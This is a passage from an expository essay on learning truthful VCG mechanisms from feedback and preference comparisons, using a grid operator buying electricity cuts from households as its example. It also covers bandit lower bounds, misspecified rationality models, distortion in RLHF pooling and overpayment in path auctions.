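But any remaining error would repeat every evening. If the planner stopped asking questions after estimating A's rate at 0.125 instead of 0.1, the extra 25p an evening would add up to £500 over 2,000 evenings. By asking more questions later, the planner could correct the error and detect changes in costs.

Asking more hypothetical questions won't help if people misjudge what they have never experienced. Kandasamy and colleagues designed their mechanism for agents who learn an allocation's value only by trying it. A household that has never switched its heating off on a winter evening may be in the same position. If A imagines the cold to be a quarter worse than it is, its answers will lead the planner towards a rate of 0.125 instead of the true 0.1. If all three households make the same mistake, the allocation will still be the best one, but the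 operator's VCG payments will rise by a quarter, from £53.33 to £66.67 a round. The guarantee for honest agents doesn't cover a household that sincerely underestimates its discomfort, because the theorem defines honesty by true costs.

Real trials would reduce this problem, but a household has to live through both options to compare them, probably on evenings with different weather. The planner could use questionnaires for most comparisons and pay for real trials of a few moderate cuts. As long as it set the trials and payments in advance, they would give households no new reason to lie.

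## Can any mechanism learn faster?

When nobody has a reason to lie, a learner that repeatedly chooses among options of unknown value can keep its total loss over $T$ rounds to about $\sqrt{T}$. The multi-round algorithm for learning from comparisons guarantees only about $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that means a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000. Either a better algorithm exists, or dealing with self-interested agents makes learning slower. Researchers have proved several relevant limits, but under different assumptions about what the planner can observe and how strict the honesty requirement is.

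### Advertising slots

*Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins, 2008) studies a website with one advertising slot. Each advertiser knows what a click is worth to it and reports a value per click, honestly or not, before the first round. Nobody knows how often visitors will click on each ad. In each round the site shows one ad and observes whether the visitor clicks, and after the last round it charges the advertisers. Welfare regret is the value lost compared with always showing the best ad.

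The standard of honesty is strict. An honest bid must be an advertiser's best choice whatever the others bid and whatever visitors do, so that no advertiser regrets its honesty even after seeing every click. Let $C_i(x)$ be the number of clicks that advertiser $i$ would get by bidding $x$, with everything else fixed. By a theorem of Roger Myerson's, which Archer and Tardos generalised, $C_i$ must never fall as the bid rises. If an advertiser with no value for clicks pays nothing, advertiser $i$ must also pay exactly

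$$p_i = b_i\,C_i(b_i) - \int_0^{b_i} C_i(x)\,dx.$$

In effect, an advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have won each click. To calculate that price, the site has to know what would have happened at every lower bid, which it often can't.

Suppose a site has two advertisers, A and B, and two rounds. B's bid is fixed, and visitors always click on A's ad when they see it. If A bids more than 60p, the site shows A's ad twice. If A bids between 40p and 60p, the site shows B's ad first and switches to A's only if nobody clicks. If A bids less than 40p, the site shows B's ad twice.

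A bids £1 and gets two clicks. If B's ad would have failed in the first round, A could have won one click with a bid of 40p and the other with 60p, so it should pay £1. If B's ad would have succeeded, A would have needed to bid 60p for each click, so it should pay £1.20. But the site never showed B's ad, so it can't determine which price is right.

Neither price makes honest bidding the best choice in both cases. If the site always charges £1 and B's ad would have succeeded, an advertiser with a value of 55p per click can bid £1 and get clicks worth £1.10 for £1. If the site always charges £1.20 and B's ad would have failed, an advertiser with a value of 65p per click makes 10p by bidding honestly, but could make 25p by bidding 50p and buying one click for 40p.

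Babaioff and colleagues prove that this problem arises whenever bids affect which ad is chosen in a round whose clicks influence later choices. A deterministic, truthful mechanism for two advertisers must therefore ignore the bids in every round whose clicks influence later choices. The proof needs mild technical conditions, for example that converting all bids from pounds to pence doesn't change which ad is chosen.

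This increases welfare regret. An ordinary learning algorithm shows promising ads more often while it keeps learning. A truthful mechanism of this kind can't cut short its tests of an ad because the advertiser's bid is low, and feedback from rounds outside the tests can't change its later choices. Like the multi-round algorithm for comparisons, it must balance testing too much against testing too little. With $k$ advertisers, its welfare regret is at least of order $k^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. A simple mechanism matches this bound up to logarithmic factors by showing the ads in turn for a fixed number of rounds and then showing the best one for the rest.

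The gap is wider when one ad is clearly the best. An ordinary algorithm's loss then grows only with the logarithm of $T$, but a mechanism that separates testing from use and has a worst-case loss that grows as $T^{2/3}$ must lose almost that much here too.

For more than two advertisers, the bound also assumes that a change in one advertiser's bid never moves the slot from one rival to another. Babaioff and colleagues leave open whether the bound holds without this assumption.

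Devanur and Kakade (2009), in *The Price of Truthfulness for Pay-Per-Click Auctions*, find the same rate for the seller's revenue, measured against a second-price auction that knows the click rates. The winner's payment depends on how often people click on the losers' ads, so a site that mostly shows the winner's ad learns too little to set the price. Requiring truthfulness multiplies a loss of $\sqrt{T}$ by $T^{1/6}$, which is 10 for a million rounds. The bound still holds if the mechanism has a small probability of not being truthful. It also covers randomised mechanisms if honesty is best whatever the random draws.

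How fast a mechanism can learn depends a lot on how far ahead advertisers look. Feng, Liaw and Zhou (2024), in *Improved Online Learning Algorithms for CTR Prediction in Ad Auctions*, assume that advertisers care only about the current round, so none will accept a loss in one round to distort prices in later ones. Under this assumption, they design a mechanism whose revenue regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$.

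### Letting chance set the payment

Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010), in *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, reach $\sqrt{T}$ with a randomised mechanism. The site never works out the correct payment. It makes a random charge that equals the correct payment on average:

1. With a small probability $\mu$, the site replaces an advertiser's bid with a random lower one. Otherwise it leaves the bid alone.
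2. It runs the whole sequence of rounds once, using the resulting bids.
3. It charges each advertiser its original bid for every click.
4. If it lowered an advertiser's bid, it also refunds that advertiser $1/\mu$ times the charge.

The refund replaces the integral in Myerson's formula. A standard way to estimate the area under a curve is to measure its height at a random point and multiply by the width. The site measures the height of the curve $C_i$ by lowering the bid to a random level and running the auction there. It multiplies the estimate by $1/\mu$ because it takes this measurement only a fraction $\mu$ of the time.

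In the two-round example, let $\mu$ be 1%. A usually pays £2 for its two clicks. When the site lowers A's bid, the new bid is almost equally likely to be anywhere between zero and £1. About 40% of the time it stays above 60p, and A gets two clicks and a £200 refund. About 20% of the time it lands between 40p and 60p, and A gets one click, plus a £100 refund if B's ad fails or nothing if it succeeds. The average refund is therefore about £1 if B's ad would have failed and 80p if it would have succeeded, so A pays £1 or £1.20 on average, as it should. The site no longer needs to guess whether B's ad would have succeeded, because the refund depends on that only in runs where the site has shown the ad.

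The method needs a learning algorithm that never gives an advertiser fewer clicks for a higher bid. A standard algorithm, UCB1, meets this condition on average but not for every pattern of clicks. For example, if visitors would click on neither of two ads in the first round but on either one in the second, an advertiser might gain by bidding less to lose the first round and win the second. Babaioff and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that shows the ads in rotation and permanently drops one once it is clearly worth less than another. The dropped ad's turns go to one of the remaining ads, and the algorithm ignores the clicks from those turns. Welfare regret with $n$ advertisers is of order $\sqrt{nT\log T}$. Bidding honestly is best for every pattern of clicks, on average over the site's random draws.

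The drawback is the size of the refunds. The proof sets $\mu$ to $1/T$, so if there are a million rounds, the site lowers a given advertiser's bid with probability one in a million. The site would then owe about £10 billion to an advertiser that had bid £1 and still received 10,000 clicks after its bid was lowered. Setting $\mu$ to $1/\sqrt{T}$ would reduce this refund to about £10 million and preserve the $\sqrt{T}$ rate for a fixed number of advertisers, but the site would have to pay refunds a thousand times as often. Babaioff and colleagues report that Wilkens and Sivan later proved that, in the worst case, no method of this kind can offer a better trade-off between lost welfare and erratic payments.

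An honest advertiser never loses money under this scheme, because the site never charges more than the advertiser's bid. But the truthfulness guarantee holds only for advertisers that maximize their average payoff. An advertiser that ignores one-in-a-million chances would see an ordinary pay-as-bid auction and have the usual reasons to misstate its value.

The same method works for suppliers with costs, except that the planner's occasional changes raise their claims instead of lowering them. Each supplier's cost must depend on a single private number, which would fit household A but not a household with different costs for each room. *Multi-parameter Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (2013) extends the method to agents with several private numbers, under a much more restrictive condition on the allocation rule.

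### When only the agents can supply the feedback

A website can count clicks itself, but a grid operator can learn about a household's discomfort only from the household. The mechanism by Kandasamy and colleagues is closer to the grid operator's case. After each round, agents report a number that varies randomly around a true value between 0 and 1. An agent can therefore lie in every round, not just in an opening bid.

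Kandasamy and colleagues measure three kinds of regret relative to exact VCG. Welfare regret $R^w$ is the total value lost. The agents' regret $R^a$ is the shortfall in their combined utility, and the planner's regret $R^p$ is the shortfall in the planner's own utility. Payments only move money between the two sides, so $R^a$ and $R^p$ add up to $R^w$. The planner can make its own regret as small as it likes by overcharging, but this raises the agents' regret.

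With $n$ agents and at least $128n$ rounds, any algorithm will face some problem in which, on average,

$$\max\big(nR^w,\; R^a,\; R^p\big) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{50}(n-1)^{4/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

This holds even if every agent is honest. The difficulty comes from the pivot term, which may depend on allocations that the planner would otherwise never choose.

The proof uses two situations that are hard to tell apart. With three agents, outcome 0 gives each agent a value of ½ in both situations. In outcome 1, agent 1 gets nothing, while the other two each get ½ in one situation and slightly more, ½ + δ, in the other. Outcomes 2 and 3 follow the same pattern, with agents 2 and 3 respectively getting nothing.

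Outcome 0 is best in both situations, with a total value of 1.5, but the VCG prices differ. The other agents get a total of 1 in outcome 0. Without agent 1, they could get 1 in one situation and 1 + 2δ in the other, so agent 1 should pay nothing in the former and 2δ in the latter. The planner can find out which price is right only by choosing outcomes 1, 2 and 3, and each attempt loses about half a unit of value.

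For a million rounds, the proof sets δ to about 0.016. A planner that never experimented and guessed wrong would misprice each agent by 0.032 a round, or about 95,000 units in total. It would need several thousand experiments to detect such a small difference in noisy reports. A larger δ would take fewer experiments to detect, while the mistake would matter less with a smaller one. The formula gives only about 500 units for these numbers, so it shows how fast the loss grows but not how large it is likely to be.

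The grid operator has the same problem, since household A's payment depends on an allocation that costs £40 when the best one costs £20. But the operator can avoid this problem by working out the cost of a large cut from the costs of smaller ones, or by asking households hypothetical questions. The proof excludes both methods because it treats the allocations as unrelated and assumes that agents report only on what they have just experienced.

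### Which rounds should the planner learn from?

The algorithm by Kandasamy and colleagues matches the $T^{2/3}$ rate whether it learns only from exploration rounds or from all rounds. The table compares the two versions' guarantees, leaving out constants and logarithms. $K$ is the number of rounds it takes to give every agent every possible allocation, and $M$ is the number of allocations an agent can receive.

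| | Learning from exploration rounds only | Learning from all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's total gain from lying | At most $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | At most $nK^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
| What the other agents may do | Lie in any way, as long as they don't react to past allocations | Report on each allocation in a consistent way, as honest agents do |
| An honest agent's total loss | At most $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | At most $\sqrt{MT}$ |
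| Largest of the three regrets | At most $n^2K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | At most $n^2K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |

Learning from all rounds makes it much safer for an honest agent to take part, since its possible loss grows only as $\sqrt{T}$. This version protects less well against lying, so Kandasamy and colleagues recommend it for settings where agents are unlikely to be very strategic. It might suit cloud customers whose software reports its own performance automatically. It looks riskier for something like the British flexibility service, where several bidders kept adjusting their prices.

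Even this version needs separate exploration rounds. Without them, it would settle on the allocations that look best and learn too little about those that matter only for payments. These rounds keep its welfare regret guarantee at $T^{2/3}$ as well.

The planner must also decide who bears the uncertainty about prices. It can calculate each payment from cautious estimates that favour the agents or from estimates that favour itself, and the choice doesn't affect welfare. If it favours itself, the bound on each agent's regret grows in proportion to $n$. Favouring the agents avoids that growth, but the bound on the planner's regret then grows with $n^2$.

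Agents that already know their values can do better by stating them before the first round. If the planner learns only from exploration rounds and uses prices that favour the agents, these agents cannot gain by lying or lose by taking part. These guarantees are exact because the planner does not have to estimate anything about these agents.

### A market that doesn't reset

So far, each round has started afresh. But a house that went without heating last night may start tonight colder. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments* (Leon and Etesami, 2025) studies a market in which each allocation changes the state, which carries over to the next round. The planner knows neither the agents' values nor how the state changes.

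The algorithm works in episodes of increasing length. Each episode begins with free rounds, in which the planner applies its new policy and waits for the effects of the old one to fade. It then charges VCG payments for a longer stretch. Throughout, the planner chooses every allocation with at least a small probability, so that it can estimate how well the other agents would do under policies that leave one agent out, without running those policies.

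This constant experimenting adds a small amount $\epsilon$ per agent to the loss in every round, for a total proportional to $\epsilon T$. Leon and Etesami state that a planner who knows $T$ in advance can keep all three regrets to order $T^{2/3}$ by setting $\epsilon$ to about $T^{-1/3}$. That appears too optimistic, because their bound also grows as $\delta^{-1/3}$, where $\delta$ here measures how often the planner tries every allocation, and $\delta$ generally has to shrink along with $\epsilon$. If the two are proportional, the best rate the bound can give is $T^{3/4}$. Leon and Etesami don't prove a lower bound of their own.

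The average gain from lying goes to zero in the long run if the other agents report consistently. The model also requires that any state can follow any other in one round, whatever the planner does. For example, a household that has just insulated its loft would need to have some chance of losing the insulation by the next round.

### Does welfare regret have to grow this fast?

For a planner that learns from comparisons and accepts approximate truthfulness, none of these proofs settles the matter. The table shows what each assumes.

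| Result | What the planner observes | Kind of honesty | Loss measured | Growth with $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babaioff and colleagues, deterministic | Clicks | Best for every pattern of clicks | Welfare | At least $T^{2/3}$ |
| Devanur and Kakade | Clicks | Best for every pattern of clicks, or nearly every one | Revenue | At least $T^{2/3}$ |
| Babaioff and colleagues, randomised | Clicks | Best on average over the mechanism's random draws | Welfare | About $\sqrt{T}$ achieved |
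| Feng and colleagues | Clicks | For advertisers that care only about the current round | Revenue | $\sqrt{T}$ achieved |
| Kandasamy and colleagues | Numbers that agents report | All agents assumed honest | Largest of three regrets | At least $T^{2/3}$ |

The advertising bounds apply to exactly truthful mechanisms, so they might not hold for a mechanism that allows small gains from lying. Babaioff and colleagues warn that if agents can gain even slightly by lying, they may expect others to lie and then have more reason to do so themselves, with unpredictable results.

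The bound by Kandasamy and colleagues doesn't rule out low welfare regret. In their hard example, a planner that always chose outcome 0 would have no welfare regret and would get only the payments wrong.

Ahmed and Ghasemi's more recent paper, *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026), does concern comparisons. In each round, a system shows two options to a group of users and learns which one each user prefers. They prove that regret grows at least as $T^{2/3}\min(K,D)^{1/3}$, where $K$ here is the number of options and $D$ the number of users. However, they aim to maximise the product of the users' utilities, which falls to zero if anyone gets nothing. They also score each option by how often it beats a user's favourite, so the system has to keep showing that favourite even if everyone else hates it. A planner that adds up costs can compare any two options and doesn't have this problem. The paper's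 model also has no payments or lying. With a single user, as Ahmed and Ghasemi note, regret from comparisons can grow as slowly as $\log T$, so comparisons alone don't force the slower rate.

A rough calculation for the three households suggests that welfare regret could grow more slowly than $T^{2/3}$. Suppose they are honest, and the operator knows that each household's cost is some rate times the square of its cut. The operator could vary each cut by a small amount $x$ around its current best estimate and ask which of the two cuts the household preferred. Social cost is nearly flat around the best allocation, so the variation costs about $x^2$ a round. After $t$ rounds, the error in the estimated rates is about $1/(x\sqrt{t})$, and the resulting misallocation costs about the square of that. Over $T$ rounds the loss comes to roughly

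$$x^2\,T + \frac{\log T}{x^2},$$

which grows only as $\sqrt{T\log T}$ if the operator chooses $x$ well.

Payments are more sensitive to errors in the rates, because they change in direct proportion to those errors. With variations that small, the payment errors would add up to about $T^{3/4}$. The operator could reduce them to $T^{2/3}$ by making larger variations, but welfare regret would then also rise to $T^{2/3}$, the rate that Kandasamy and colleagues found for the largest of their three regrets.

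The calculation assumes honest answers. The operator would choose questions based on its current estimates, so A's answers would influence what it asks B and C. The existing truthfulness proof for comparisons requires that no participant's answers affect what the others are asked. It remains an open question whether a mechanism without that separation could reach $\sqrt{T}$ and still leave little to gain from lying.

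## What if people do not choose as the model assumes?

The guarantees for learned costs assume that honest answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a rationality parameter that the planner knows. If this assumption is wrong, the planner's estimates can converge to the wrong values, and asking more questions won't correct them.

Suppose household A's answers follow its preferences twice as closely as the planner assumes. When two cuts differ by £1, A picks the cheaper one 88% of the time instead of 73%, and the planner concludes that the difference is £2. It therefore estimates A's rate at 0.2 instead of 0.1 and has each household cut 6.67 kWh. A's utility is £17.78, but A could raise this to £20 by making its answers more erratic. This £2.22 gain remains however many questions the planner asks. If the planner had used the right rationality parameter, 10,000 answers about a 5 kWh cut would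 typically have reduced the gain to about a tenth of a penny.

The truthfulness proof limits an agent's gain to the planner's error in the difference between the agent's costs under two allocations, whatever caused the error. Here the planner estimates that cutting 10 kWh instead of 6.67 kWh would cost A another £11.11, but the true figure is £5.56. The error, and therefore the limit on A's gain, is still £5.56. This doesn't contradict the theorem by Landolt and colleagues, because A's answers were never honest by their definition. Their paper leaves guarantees under a wrong model as an open problem.

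If all three households were twice as consistent as assumed, the errors would cancel out in the allocation but not in the payments. The operator would pay £106.67 instead of £53.33, and A could still gain £3.33 by appearing cheaper.

### Measuring consistency with money

Landolt and colleagues suggest a remedy in an appendix. The planner first estimates A's weights as before, which gives the true weights multiplied by A's rationality parameter $\beta_i$. It then offers A the same cut at two payments. The cost of the cut is the same in both offers, so A chooses the higher payment with probability $\sigma(\beta_i \Delta p)$, where $\Delta p$ is the difference in pay. If A chooses the offer that pays £1 more 88% of the time, $\beta_i$ is 2. Dividing the estimated rate of 0.2 by 2 gives the true rate, 0.1.

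After $K$ questions of each kind, the error in any cost difference is, with high probability, at most

$$\frac{2}{\beta_i}\left(\gamma_1\sqrt{\frac{d}{K-d(d+1)/2}} + 2BL\,\gamma_2\right).$$

Here $\gamma_1$ plays the same role as $\gamma_K$ in the original error bound, and $\gamma_2$ limits the error in the estimate of $\beta_i$. The whole bound is of order $\epsilon_K/\beta_i$, up to logarithmic factors, so it still shrinks as the planner asks more questions.

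The bound is weakest when an agent answers almost at random. If $\beta_i$ is 0.1, the bound is about ten times as large as when $\beta_i$ is 1. The bound also requires $\gamma_2 \le \beta_i/2$, so the planner must already know $\beta_i$ to within half its value. With a payment difference of £1, the planner would need about 1,600 answers to bring the typical error down to that level. A £10 difference would reduce this to about 20 answers, but the planner doesn't know in advance how large a difference it needs. If an agent answers completely at random, both estimates are close to zero and their ratio could be almost anything.

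The payment questions may also be too easy. Choosing £2 over £1 for the same cut requires no trade-off, and the theory in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) treats such comparisons as the easiest. A might have a rationality parameter of 2 when it weighs different cuts and 6 when it only compares payments. The planner would then divide 0.2 by 6 and have A cut 15 kWh. A's utility would fall to £15, so it could gain £5 by lying, more than twice as much as without the remedy.

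In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) recommend measuring consistency separately for each type of feedback. They measure it by giving people a known goal and checking how closely their answers follow it. In their simulations, overestimating consistency did more harm than underestimating it, because the learner gave too much weight to people's mistakes.

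A VCG planner also has reason to prefer underestimating consistency to overestimating it, because overestimating makes costs look too small. If the operator thought all three households were three times as consistent as they are, it would pay B £3.89 for a cut that costs B £5. The direction of the error matters less for efficiency. Overestimating or underestimating A's consistency by a factor of two raises the social cost by the same £2.22.

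A safer method is to attach money to the cuts being compared, as in the earlier example of an extra 80p for a larger cut, and vary the amount. The planner would then estimate a coefficient $\beta_i$ for money and a coefficient of size $\beta_i\theta_i$ for the squared cut. Dividing the size of the second by the first gives A's rate in pounds, estimated from choices between cuts, which are the choices that matter here.

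Economists routinely calculate such ratios. Some instead write the model in willingness-to-pay space, where the money value is itself a coefficient. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, explains that this gives the same estimates and standard errors as preference space, which keeps the coefficients separate, when the coefficients don't vary randomly between people. Preference space is easier to fit, because in willingness-to-pay space the fitting procedure can fail to find the right estimates if it starts from poor values.

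### The household that never makes mistakes

A household that always names its true favourite can cause a much larger error. If the planner repeatedly asks A to choose between a 10 kWh cut and no cut, A always chooses no cut, and the planner settles on the highest rate it allows. If that rate is 0.5, A cuts only 3.33 kWh and has a utility of £11.11, £8.89 less than it could have had. The model's definition counts A as dishonest even though A is sincere in the ordinary sense, so a planner that told A to answer honestly for its own good would be giving it bad advice.

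Landolt and colleagues mention that agents might adjust how long they think until their answers are as noisy as the model requires, but accept that this may be difficult in practice.

Ordinary households may look much like this one, because D-optimal design repeats a few questions many times. Someone who answers the same question 49 times in one sitting will probably remember their first answer and repeat it, but the model treats the answers as 49 independent draws. Asking the two-room household 1,000 questions could then reveal only that it dislikes having both rooms cold and minds cold more in one room than in the other.

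*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds a similar limit when an observer watches an agent that is learning to act well. In general, the observer can identify only the agent's preferred action in each situation. To learn more, the observer needs choices that reveal something about the agent's preferences among the other actions.

When the questions offer money, a household that never makes mistakes becomes the easiest to learn from. Household A accepts a 5 kWh cut for any payment above £2.50 and refuses anything less. Starting with a range of £0 to £10 and halving it with each question, the planner could find this threshold to within a penny in ten questions. Each question would depend only on A's own earlier answers, so the truthfulness proof would still hold. But the planner must not simply pay A its threshold, because that would give A the same reason to exaggerate as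 under pay-as-bid.

### The wrong features

Suppose a cut of $a$ kWh really costs A $0.01a^3$ pounds, while the planner assumes that the cost grows with the square of the cut. A 10 kWh cut still costs £10, but a 5 kWh cut costs £1.25 instead of £2.50. The planner estimates A's rate at 0.05 if it compares a 5 kWh cut with no cut, and at 0.1 if it compares a 10 kWh cut with no cut. A could gain £8.79 by lying in the first case and £0.65 in the second.

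Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when the true choice probabilities don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, fitting the model converges to the closest probabilities that do, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The error in the planner's estimate therefore depends on which questions it asks.

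Questions about large cuts, which this seems to favour, are very sensitive to careless mistakes. Suppose A's costs are quadratic after all, but A ticks a box at random in 2% of its answers. It then picks a 10 kWh cut over no cut about 1% of the time, instead of 0.005%. The planner estimates the cost of that cut at £4.60 instead of £10, and A could gain £2.74 by answering differently. With the 5 kWh question, the same carelessness lowers the estimated rate only from 0.1 to 0.095.

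*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that an arbitrarily small error in a learner's model of people's behaviour can cause a large error in the goals it infers from their demonstrations. Under extra assumptions, the error in the inferred goals grows at most in proportion to the error in the model.

Comparing 10 kWh with 9 kWh would avoid most of both problems. If A's costs are cubic, the resulting allocation leaves A only about 7p to gain. If its costs are quadratic and A is careless, the estimated rate is still 0.097. The question is also about as informative as the 5 kWh one. This comparison works because the best allocation depends on what one more kilowatt-hour would cost near the cut A will make. But the payments to B and C depend on what much larger cuts would cost A, and the planner still has to guess those costs from the assumed curve.

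The planner can discover that it has the wrong features by asking about several sizes of cut, since no single rate would fit all of A's answers. A planner using D-optimal design for one feature would miss the problem because it would keep asking the same question. Adding the cube as a second feature would let the model fit the curve, but by the earlier error bound, keeping the same accuracy would take about four times as many questions.

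### Costs that change, and costs that others know about

If costs keep changing, old answers create a lasting reason to lie. Suppose A's rate rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and half of its answers about a 5 kWh cut predate the change. The planner then estimates the rate at about 0.126, below the midpoint of 0.15, because the model gives more weight to the times A accepted the cut. A could gain £1.44 by exaggerating. More answers would remove this gain only if they replaced the old ones before A's costs changed again.

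A different problem arises when one household knows something about everyone's costs. Suppose all rates double on a freezing night, and only B has seen a reliable forecast. The best allocation is the same whether or not it freezes, but the VCG payment to B is £11.67 if the planner expects a mild night and £23.33 if it expects frost, because frost makes it more expensive for A and C to replace B. B therefore gains by always predicting frost.

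*Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of problem. Earlier work had shown that when agents have several kinds of private information about one another's payoffs, mechanisms based only on their reports often cannot be both efficient and truthful. The paper adds an example where no such mechanism can be both, even though each agent's private signal is a single number and payoffs have a structure that had previously helped. Here, truthful means that no agent would regret having reported honestly after learning what the others knew, provided the others were honest too.

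Their solution is to choose the allocation from the reports but calculate the VCG payments later, using data on what happened. The grid operator could read a thermometer the next morning and pay B £11.67 if the night was mild, whatever B had predicted. The method is exact if the data fully reveal the conditions, or if they give an unbiased estimate and payoffs are linear in the conditions. If the estimate is only consistent, meaning it approaches the truth as data accumulate, then under some regularity assumptions the possible gain from lying shrinks at essentially the same rate as the estimate's error.

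An earlier proposal by Claudio Mezzetti has agents report their actual payoffs afterwards. Households would have to judge their exact payoff from the evening, and would neither gain nor lose by reporting it correctly. If the planner measures the outdoor temperature instead, it doesn't need this second report. To combine this measurement with learning from comparisons, the planner could ask households to compare cuts at several outdoor temperatures, then use the estimates for the temperature it later measures.

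### Pooling people who disagree

Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single set of scores. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much welfare this pooling can lose. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

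To see how pooling loses information, suppose a fifth of users value response X at 1 and every other response at 0. The other users value X at 0 and every other response at 0.1. With a rationality parameter of 5, each response wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. The pooled data make all responses look equally good, even though X has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08 each.

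Gölz and colleagues build cases of this kind to prove that if each person answers one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible responses. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and everyone has the same rationality parameter $\beta$. The limit is 1.08 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 2.5 when it is 5. RLHF does worse: for large $\beta$, its distortion is at least about $\beta$, and it can grow exponentially with $\beta$ if the trained model must stay close to its starting version. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible bound in both cases. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other permitted mixture would beat in an average comparison.

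These lower bounds don't apply to a planner that asks each household many questions, estimates each household's utilities separately and adds up the estimates. Gölz and colleagues point out that enough answers from one person reveal that person's utilities up to a constant, which would bring the distortion down to 1. Their lower bound for people who answer several questions covers only methods that rarely choose an option that loses to every other by majority vote. A planner that adds up utilities would choose X even if X narrowly lost to every other option, so that bound doesn't cover it.

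Separate estimates still need a common scale. If households differ in consistency and the planner ignores this, it minimises a weighted sum of their costs, where each household's weight is its rationality parameter. A decisive household then counts for more than a hesitant one with the same costs.

Pooling is less harmful among people who agree. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the best possible bound to every group in a chosen collection at once, even if the groups overlap. Distortion approaches 1 in a group whose members nearly all share a favourite, if the method can choose it. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without groups.

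This result would not help the grid operator much, because every household's favourite option is to cut nothing, and the operator needs to know how much each household minds cutting more.

### Answers without a stable preference

A better model of noise won't help if a household has no settled view of what a cold bedroom is worth. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for unsettled preferences like this in two datasets of human ratings used in AI research. In one of them, PRISM, people score chatbot responses out of 100. When the same person scored two near-identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

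In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, scores for equivalent but differently worded prompts differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One participant gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent one. The 17% figure comes from only three pairs of prompts, and both datasets contain scores instead of comparisons, so neither gives an error rate for household questionnaires. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

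One argument is that a richer noise model can't by itself show what people prefer. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, the planner can reasonably infer a weak preference, but that inference is wrong if the person has no preference or if their choice depends on wording that should be irrelevant.

A household with no opinion is a particular danger for a VCG planner. If C answers every comparison at random, the planner concludes that all cuts cost C the same amount, zero, and assigns C the whole 20 kWh. If C's true rate is 0.2, it loses £53.33, the same as if it had claimed to have no costs.

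The planner could protect C by repeating some questions in different words and excluding households whose answers vary too much. A household could not profit by getting itself excluded, because it would receive no work and no payment. But C would lose its usual £6.67 profit if the planner excluded it by mistake, and that risk would give it a reason to fake consistency.

Excluding people who answer inconsistently can also shift the result in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of participants gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, and removing the inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves the models trained on the data. If the households that answer inconsistently also mind the cold least, the grid operator would exclude its cheapest suppliers.

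## What do the payments cost, and can groups of agents exploit them?

In the three-household example, the operator pays £53.33 for cuts that cost the households £20. Of the £33.33 difference, £13.33 is the premium for truthfulness. The households would make the other £20 even if the operator offered one price for every kilowatt-hour. It would need to offer £2 to get 20 kWh, so the bill would be £40, and most of the cuts cost the households less than £2 per kWh. Ausubel and Milgrom note in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* that sellers generally receive a premium over the market-clearing price when a buyer uses Vickrey's design.

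An honest household's profit equals the social cost its participation saves, so households that are hard to replace earn the most. If the true rates of B and C were 0.4 instead of 0.2, A's payment would rise from £30 to £71.11, while A's cost would rise only from £10 to £17.78. More competition lowers these profits. With two households of each type, six in all, the bill would be £22.38, compared with £20 at a single price.

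A competitor can lower the bill even if the operator buys nothing from it. Suppose a power station would supply any amount at £2.25 per kilowatt-hour. The operator would not buy from it, because the households' last kilowatt-hour costs £2. But the station could partly replace a missing household, so the pivot terms fall and the bill drops from £53.33 to £44.38.

### Buying a whole route

The premium can be far larger when a job needs many agents. In Nisan's example, a planner buys a route whose links have different owners. The cheapest route has 100 links that cost £1 each, and a separate route costs £110. If any one link were unavailable, the planner would have to switch to the £110 route, so it pays each link £110 minus the £99 that the other links cost. Each link therefore receives £11, and the planner pays £1,100 for a route that costs £100.

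Archer and Tardos pointed out this problem in *Frugal path mechanisms* (2002) and proved that a broad class of truthful mechanisms can overpay as badly as VCG. In *Frugality in Path Auctions*, Elkind, Sahai and Steiglitz showed that every truthful mechanism that lets honest agents break even must, in some cases, pay at least half of VCG's premium.

Their proof is a counting argument. It starts with two separate routes of 100 links at £1 each, and raises the cost of one link on each route to £11. There are 10,000 ways to choose the two expensive links, and each time the mechanism picks one route, so the expensive link on the other route loses. Those 10,000 losses are spread over 200 links, so some link must lose to at least 50 different expensive links on the other route. The proof then keeps that link at £11 and returns every link on the other route to £1. The cheap route wins, and at least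 50 of its links would each still have won at a reported cost of £11. A truthful mechanism has to pay each winner the highest price at which it would still have won, so it pays at least £11 to each of those 50 links and at least £1 to each of the other 50, for a total of at least £600.

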